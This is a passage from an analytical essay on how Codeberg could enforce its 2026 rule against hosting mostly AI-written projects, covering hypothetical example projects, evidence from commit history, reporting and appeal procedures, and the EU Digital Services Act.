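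The answer might change if one account held many such scripts. An account can have 100 repositories before its owner has to request more, and an agent could fill them all in a weekend. Each script would be harmless, but together they would look a lot like the generated single-use software that Codeberg says it does not want to store.

### The calendar library and the map viewer

By the end of 2024, the calendar library had 20,000 hand-written lines. Since then Codex has edited 4,000 of them, replaced 5,000 and added 3,000, so the library now has 23,000. Codex made the latest change to 12,000 of these lines, or 52%, but drafted only 8,000, or 35%. A moderator who ran `git blame` could conclude that the library breaks the clause, while one who traced each line to its origin would conclude that it doesn't.

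The guidelines also give reasons for and against hosting the library. It has a significant history from before LLMs, which makes it "unlikely" to be affected "at all", but its maintainers now rely heavily on an LLM, which means it "might no longer be welcome". Codeberg worded the reassurance more firmly than the warning, so the library would probably stay.

Commit dates would provide most of the evidence. They show that 11,000 lines, or 48%, have not changed since 2024, so agents probably did not write those. Codex often leaves no commit trailers, so the moderator would have to rely largely on the maintainers to explain what it did to the 4,000 lines it edited. If it only renamed variables, it would be odd to call Codex the author of those lines.

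A moderator can decide the map viewer's case without identifying any AI-written code. The maintainer wrote 31,000 of its 40,000 lines by hand, and outside contributors wrote the other 9,000. Even if agents had written every outside contribution, the AI-generated share would be 22.5%. The moderator only has to check that the maintainer wrote the 31,000 lines by hand, which is easy if most of them date from before 2025.

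Neither text supports the worry some users had after the vote that they would have to check every patch for AI-written code or risk a ban. If the map viewer had its own rule against LLM contributions and a contributor broke it, under the guidelines the violation would count against the contributor, not the maintainer.

### The cost tracker and the backup program

The cost tracker has 5,000 lines and uses about as few resources as the receipt script. The clause bars both. But the guidelines list "LLM-written tools to ease LLM usage" among the projects that may be unwelcome, and the cost tracker fits that description almost exactly. It is also a small side project, which Codeberg would normally tolerate. The example of LLM tools is more specific, so it should probably count for more, though Codeberg has not said so.

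The subject is obvious from the project's front page, so a moderator would only need to find out who wrote the code. People who build tools for Claude Code rarely hide that they use it, and the owner may well mention it in the description. The clause would allow the tracker if the owner had written it by hand.

The backup program is the hardest case. Its developer has fifteen years of experience, read every line and rewrote 2,000 of the 9,500 lines that Claude Code had drafted. Claude still wrote 95% of the program if lines are counted by origin and 75% if they are counted by last editor, so the clause bars it either way. None of Codeberg's ten examples mentions review. Codeberg may not welcome the program because it is "written and maintained with heavy use of LLMs", but may tolerate it because it uses few resources. If several users started helping to maintain it, it would have an active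 community and probably be safe.

The decision may depend more on whether strangers get involved in the project than on how carefully the developer worked. That seems unfair to the developer, although it follows from Codeberg's view that free software is about collaboration. Session logs or commit trailers could show who drafted the code, and the developer's corrections could show that they reviewed it. But the developer would probably just admit that Claude drafted most of it.

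Moderators would do best to tolerate the backup program unless it causes trouble, because Codeberg complains about a lack of human oversight and this program has plenty. The developer can't count on their tolerance, and would be wise to ask Codeberg before moving three years of work there.

### From a report to a decision

A moderator could dismiss a complaint about the receipt script or the map viewer in a few minutes. The other four projects would need more care, starting with how the complaint arrives.

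On its *Contact* page, Codeberg asks people to use the report buttons on user profiles, issues and comments. The page does not mention a button on repositories, so someone who objects to a whole project may have to report the owner's profile or write to the abuse address. E-mails should say which part of the terms the material violates. Codeberg promises to investigate every report but warns people not to expect updates, because it is short of staff.

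Moderators have to deal with a lot of spam as well as reports about AI-written code, which leaves them less time to count generated lines. One participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy* guessed that between half and three-quarters of the accounts created each day belong to casinos, advertisers and other spammers.

A useful report would link to the repository and name specific traces, such as the podcast player's 380 trailers. Another participant in the same discussion thought blatant cases were easy to recognise from emoji-filled commit messages and boasts about improvements that the code does not contain. These signs are good reasons to look at a project, but people wrote boastful descriptions before LLMs existed.

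The moderator would then start with the records that are quickest to check. Server statistics, commit trailers and the project's own description might take twenty minutes. If they show that the project is small and harmless, or that most of the code is old, the moderator can stop there.

Otherwise the moderator should ask the owner. cyrneko describes a project whose maintainers, when a contribution seems suspicious, ask whether the contributor used AI for any part of the work, including documentation and review. They reject the contribution if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, they still discuss whether they believe it. This works well enough for a patch, because a mistaken rejection may waste only an afternoon of the contributor's work. But an owner whose project is removed by mistake could lose years of bug reports and the people who wrote them, so Codeberg would need better evidence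 than suspicion.

Codeberg should also ask a different question, since its clause allows some AI use. The map viewer's maintainer would answer yes to "Did you use AI?" despite having done nothing wrong. Asking which parts an agent wrote and how much people have changed them since would be more useful.

Owners then need time to answer or move. Codeberg could adapt the procedure for reports of illegal content at Hetzner, a German hosting company it uses for some tasks. Hetzner informs the customer, who must either remove the material or explain why the report is wrong, and provides a reply form and a reasonable deadline. The deadline could be much longer for a project that merely breaks the clause than for illegal material. SourceHut gave owners of cryptocurrency projects about two months, which seems reasonable here too. Owners usually have the code and its history on their own computers,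 but they need to copy bug reports and comments from the forge before Codeberg removes the project.

Codeberg has contacted owners first in at least one earlier dispute. People had complained that a repository called cloudflare-tor listed them as supporters of the internet company Cloudflare, apparently to shame them. Codeberg asked the maintainers to remove the names and published an explanation with its legal reasons. The complaints also covered every copy of the repository on the site. Copies would also be a problem under the clause, because removing the podcast player would achieve little if five other users had copied it. Those users may never have used an agent, but their repositories would consist of the same code.

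The maintainers of cloudflare-tor could fix their repository by deleting some lists. The owner of the podcast player would have to rewrite most of the program, so a warning would usually amount to asking the owner to leave Codeberg.

If the owner has to leave, removing the one repository should be enough. A change by the contributor floss4good gave Forgejo buttons that let administrators delete reported content or lock the user's account, but locking the account would also take away any hand-written projects the owner has. *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them* (Dr_Jeff, 2026) quotes a sentence from Codeberg's terms that lets it suspend any account "at any time" for activities that harm it, even activities the terms don't list. The title overstates the rule, since the sentence is about harm and not criticism. But "harm" is a broad word, and it would be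 a poor basis for suspending someone just for publishing a podcast player.

The last step is an appeal. Codeberg's contact page explains how to complain about moderation in its chat rooms, but gives no procedure for repositories. An owner could write to the help address, where Codeberg warns that replies take very long, or argue the case on the public issue tracker. In *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, the organisation behind Mastodon promises that users can appeal every moderation decision. Codeberg could do something similar by having a second moderator read the owner's reply. This shouldn't take much time, since few disputes are likely.

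### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online services handle what their users post, already makes some of this a legal duty. Being a non-profit probably doesn't exempt Codeberg, since the European Commission has applied the Act to Wikipedia. The text published by the Council of the EU has lighter rules for small services, but several duties apply to hosts of any size.

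Article 14 requires a service's terms to explain any restrictions on what users may post, and the procedures and tools it uses to moderate content, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". The service must tell users about significant changes to the terms and apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for rights such as freedom of expression.

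Codeberg told users about the change with a banner and a blog post, but the wording of the change is more open to challenge than the notice. "Mostly" is plain language, but it is ambiguous when applied to the calendar library, and the guidelines for how moderators will apply it are in a blog post rather than the terms. A court might still accept this, because many terms of service use words that also need interpretation, like "excessive" or "offensive". Codeberg could reduce the risk by including a tidied version of the guidelines in the terms or linking to it there.

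Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. Hosts must confirm receipt if the sender left contact details, and later tell the sender what they decided. Publishing code that Claude wrote is not illegal, so these duties do not apply to a report that a project breaks the clause, and Codeberg can reasonably tell the sender not to expect updates. A report that the backup program copies somebody's code without permission would be a claim of copyright infringement, so Codeberg would have to reply to the sender however short of staff it is.

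The Act also lists what such a report should contain: reasons, the exact location of the material, the sender's name and e-mail address, and a statement that the sender honestly believes the report is accurate. Codeberg could ask for the same from people who report AI-written projects. Providing these details would take a serious reporter five minutes and might deter someone who just dislikes the project's owner.

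Article 17 matters most to an owner who loses a project. It applies to breaches of a host's terms as well as to illegal content, and has no exemption for small hosts. When Codeberg removes a repository or suspends an account on either ground, it must give the owner a clear and specific statement of reasons, no later than when the restriction begins. Codeberg must set out the facts it relied on, the term it applied and why the project breaks that term. It must also say whether it used automated tools and how the owner can challenge the decision. Codeberg doesn't have to provide a statement for deceptive bulk advertising, which covers much of its spam, or when it has no electronic contact details for the owner.

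For the podcast player, the statement could be short. Codeberg might write that it removed the project under § 2 (1) 7 after a user's report, that 380 of the project's 400 commits name Claude, and that the owner confirmed writing about 2,000 of the 30,000 lines. It could add that it used no detector and that the owner can reply to the same address or go to court.

A moderator would find it much harder to write such a statement for the calendar library. "Codex was the last to edit 52% of the lines" is specific enough, but the owner would reply that Codex drafted only 35% of them. A moderator annoyed by the podcast player's nightly tests could not cite the clause and give only server statistics as the reason. The statement would have to explain why the project consists mostly of AI-written code, or rely instead on Codeberg's rule about unreasonable resource use.

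None of these articles requires Codeberg to question an owner before removing a project. It could comply with Article 17 by sending the owner its reasons when it removes the project. The Act sets no minimum notice, though one could argue that removing a harmless project without asking is not diligent or proportionate under Article 14.

Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from the rules on appeals in Articles 20 and 21. Under Article 20, larger platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, must not leave the answer entirely to automated tools, and must reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong. Article 21 adds a right to take the dispute to a certified outside body. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, guidance from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees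 and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or balance sheet. Codeberg has two part-time employees and a donated budget, so it is almost certainly exempt.

An owner who disagrees with Codeberg can therefore ask it to reconsider or take it to court, but has no right to any step between the two. Hardly anyone will sue over a free repository when another Forgejo site will host it the same day.

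### When the accusation is false

Suppose someone spends eight months writing a crossword editor by hand, and a stranger reports it because the code is tidy and has long comments. The repository has no commit trailers crediting an AI tool and no instruction files for one. The moderator asks the owner how they wrote it.

The owner could point to 200 small commits, including two failed attempts at the printing feature. They might also have backups of unfinished versions, or forum posts from March asking for help with a bug they fixed in April. They could offer to change part of the program on a video call while the moderator watches. Together, this evidence would convince most people.

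Each piece of evidence has a weakness. Git lets programmers put any date they like on a commit. Codeberg's own record of when each change arrived is harder to fake, but it shows when the owner published the code, not how they wrote it. An agent can also work in small steps and make failed attempts. The forum posts show that the owner struggled with a bug, but the bug could have been in code from Claude. The developer of the backup program would do just as well in the video call, because people can understand code they didn't write. Even a recording of the owner typing for 300 hours would not rule out copying from a second screen.

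The owner would therefore always lose if Codeberg demanded complete proof. It makes more sense for Codeberg to carry the burden of proof, since it claims that the owner broke the terms. It also has to state the facts behind a removal, and "the owner could not prove otherwise" is a poor reason to give.

How sure a moderator should be before removing a project depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that removing a hand-written project does four times as much harm as leaving a mostly AI-written one online. If the moderator is 70% sure that an agent wrote most of the crossword editor, the expected harm of removing it is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, and the expected harm of leaving it is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, so the moderator should leave it online. The two are equal at 80%, so the moderator should not remove a project when less sure than that. A project like the receipt script does practically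 no harm by staying online, so the moderator would have to be nearly certain to remove it, and even then removal would achieve very little.

The factor of four is a guess, but a wrongful removal probably does the greater harm. The owner loses the project's address and perhaps its contributors, and gets a public reputation for lying. It would also weaken the trust between contributors that Codeberg wants to protect.

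An owner's silence should count for little by itself, because they may be on holiday or may have stopped reading that e-mail address years ago. A moderator could go ahead without a reply in the case of the podcast player, which has 380 commit trailers, but not in the case of the crossword editor, where the only evidence is tidy code.

People may also use reports to settle scores, since anyone can call any code AI-generated. Five reports that cite the same function are no better evidence than one, particularly if they arrive within an hour of an angry post on social media. Codeberg already has a policy of generally not acting on reports that involve only rumours or behaviour elsewhere on the internet, partly to protect itself from manipulation, though it may consider them once it has a report it can act on. By the same logic, it should start a case over a link to 380 trailers, but not over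 a thread accusing the crossword editor's owner.

### What has happened since July 2026

There appears to be no public record of Codeberg removing a project under the clause, or warning an owner, in the four months since the vote. This fits its promise not to begin with a mass deletion, but it is weak evidence that there have been no removals or warnings. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires larger services to publish yearly moderation figures, but small ones are exempt, so Codeberg doesn't have to disclose how many projects it removes. Owners who were warned may have left quietly, and someone who had hidden their use of Claude would have little reason to complain in public.

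The best-known departure is still that of the Helium browser's mirrors in August. Sudhanshu K connected it with both bans, but Helium does not seem to have said publicly which of them mattered or whether it expected Codeberg to act against it.

Neither ban obviously applied to a web browser. A participant in the forum thread *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects* quotes the cryptocurrency rule, which covers "content that harms the reputation of Codeberg" and gives cryptocurrency projects as an example. On that participant's reading, a cryptocurrency project that doesn't scam anyone could stay. Helium may have left on principle, or to avoid finding out how moderators would interpret either rule.

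Others decided not to move to Codeberg at all. One person who was about to move an organisation's entire codebase there dropped the plan, despite being sceptical of LLMs, because they could not guarantee that nobody in the organisation would ever use one. Codeberg's clause doesn't require that guarantee, and the organisation's programmers could have used Claude Code for a third of their work and still complied.
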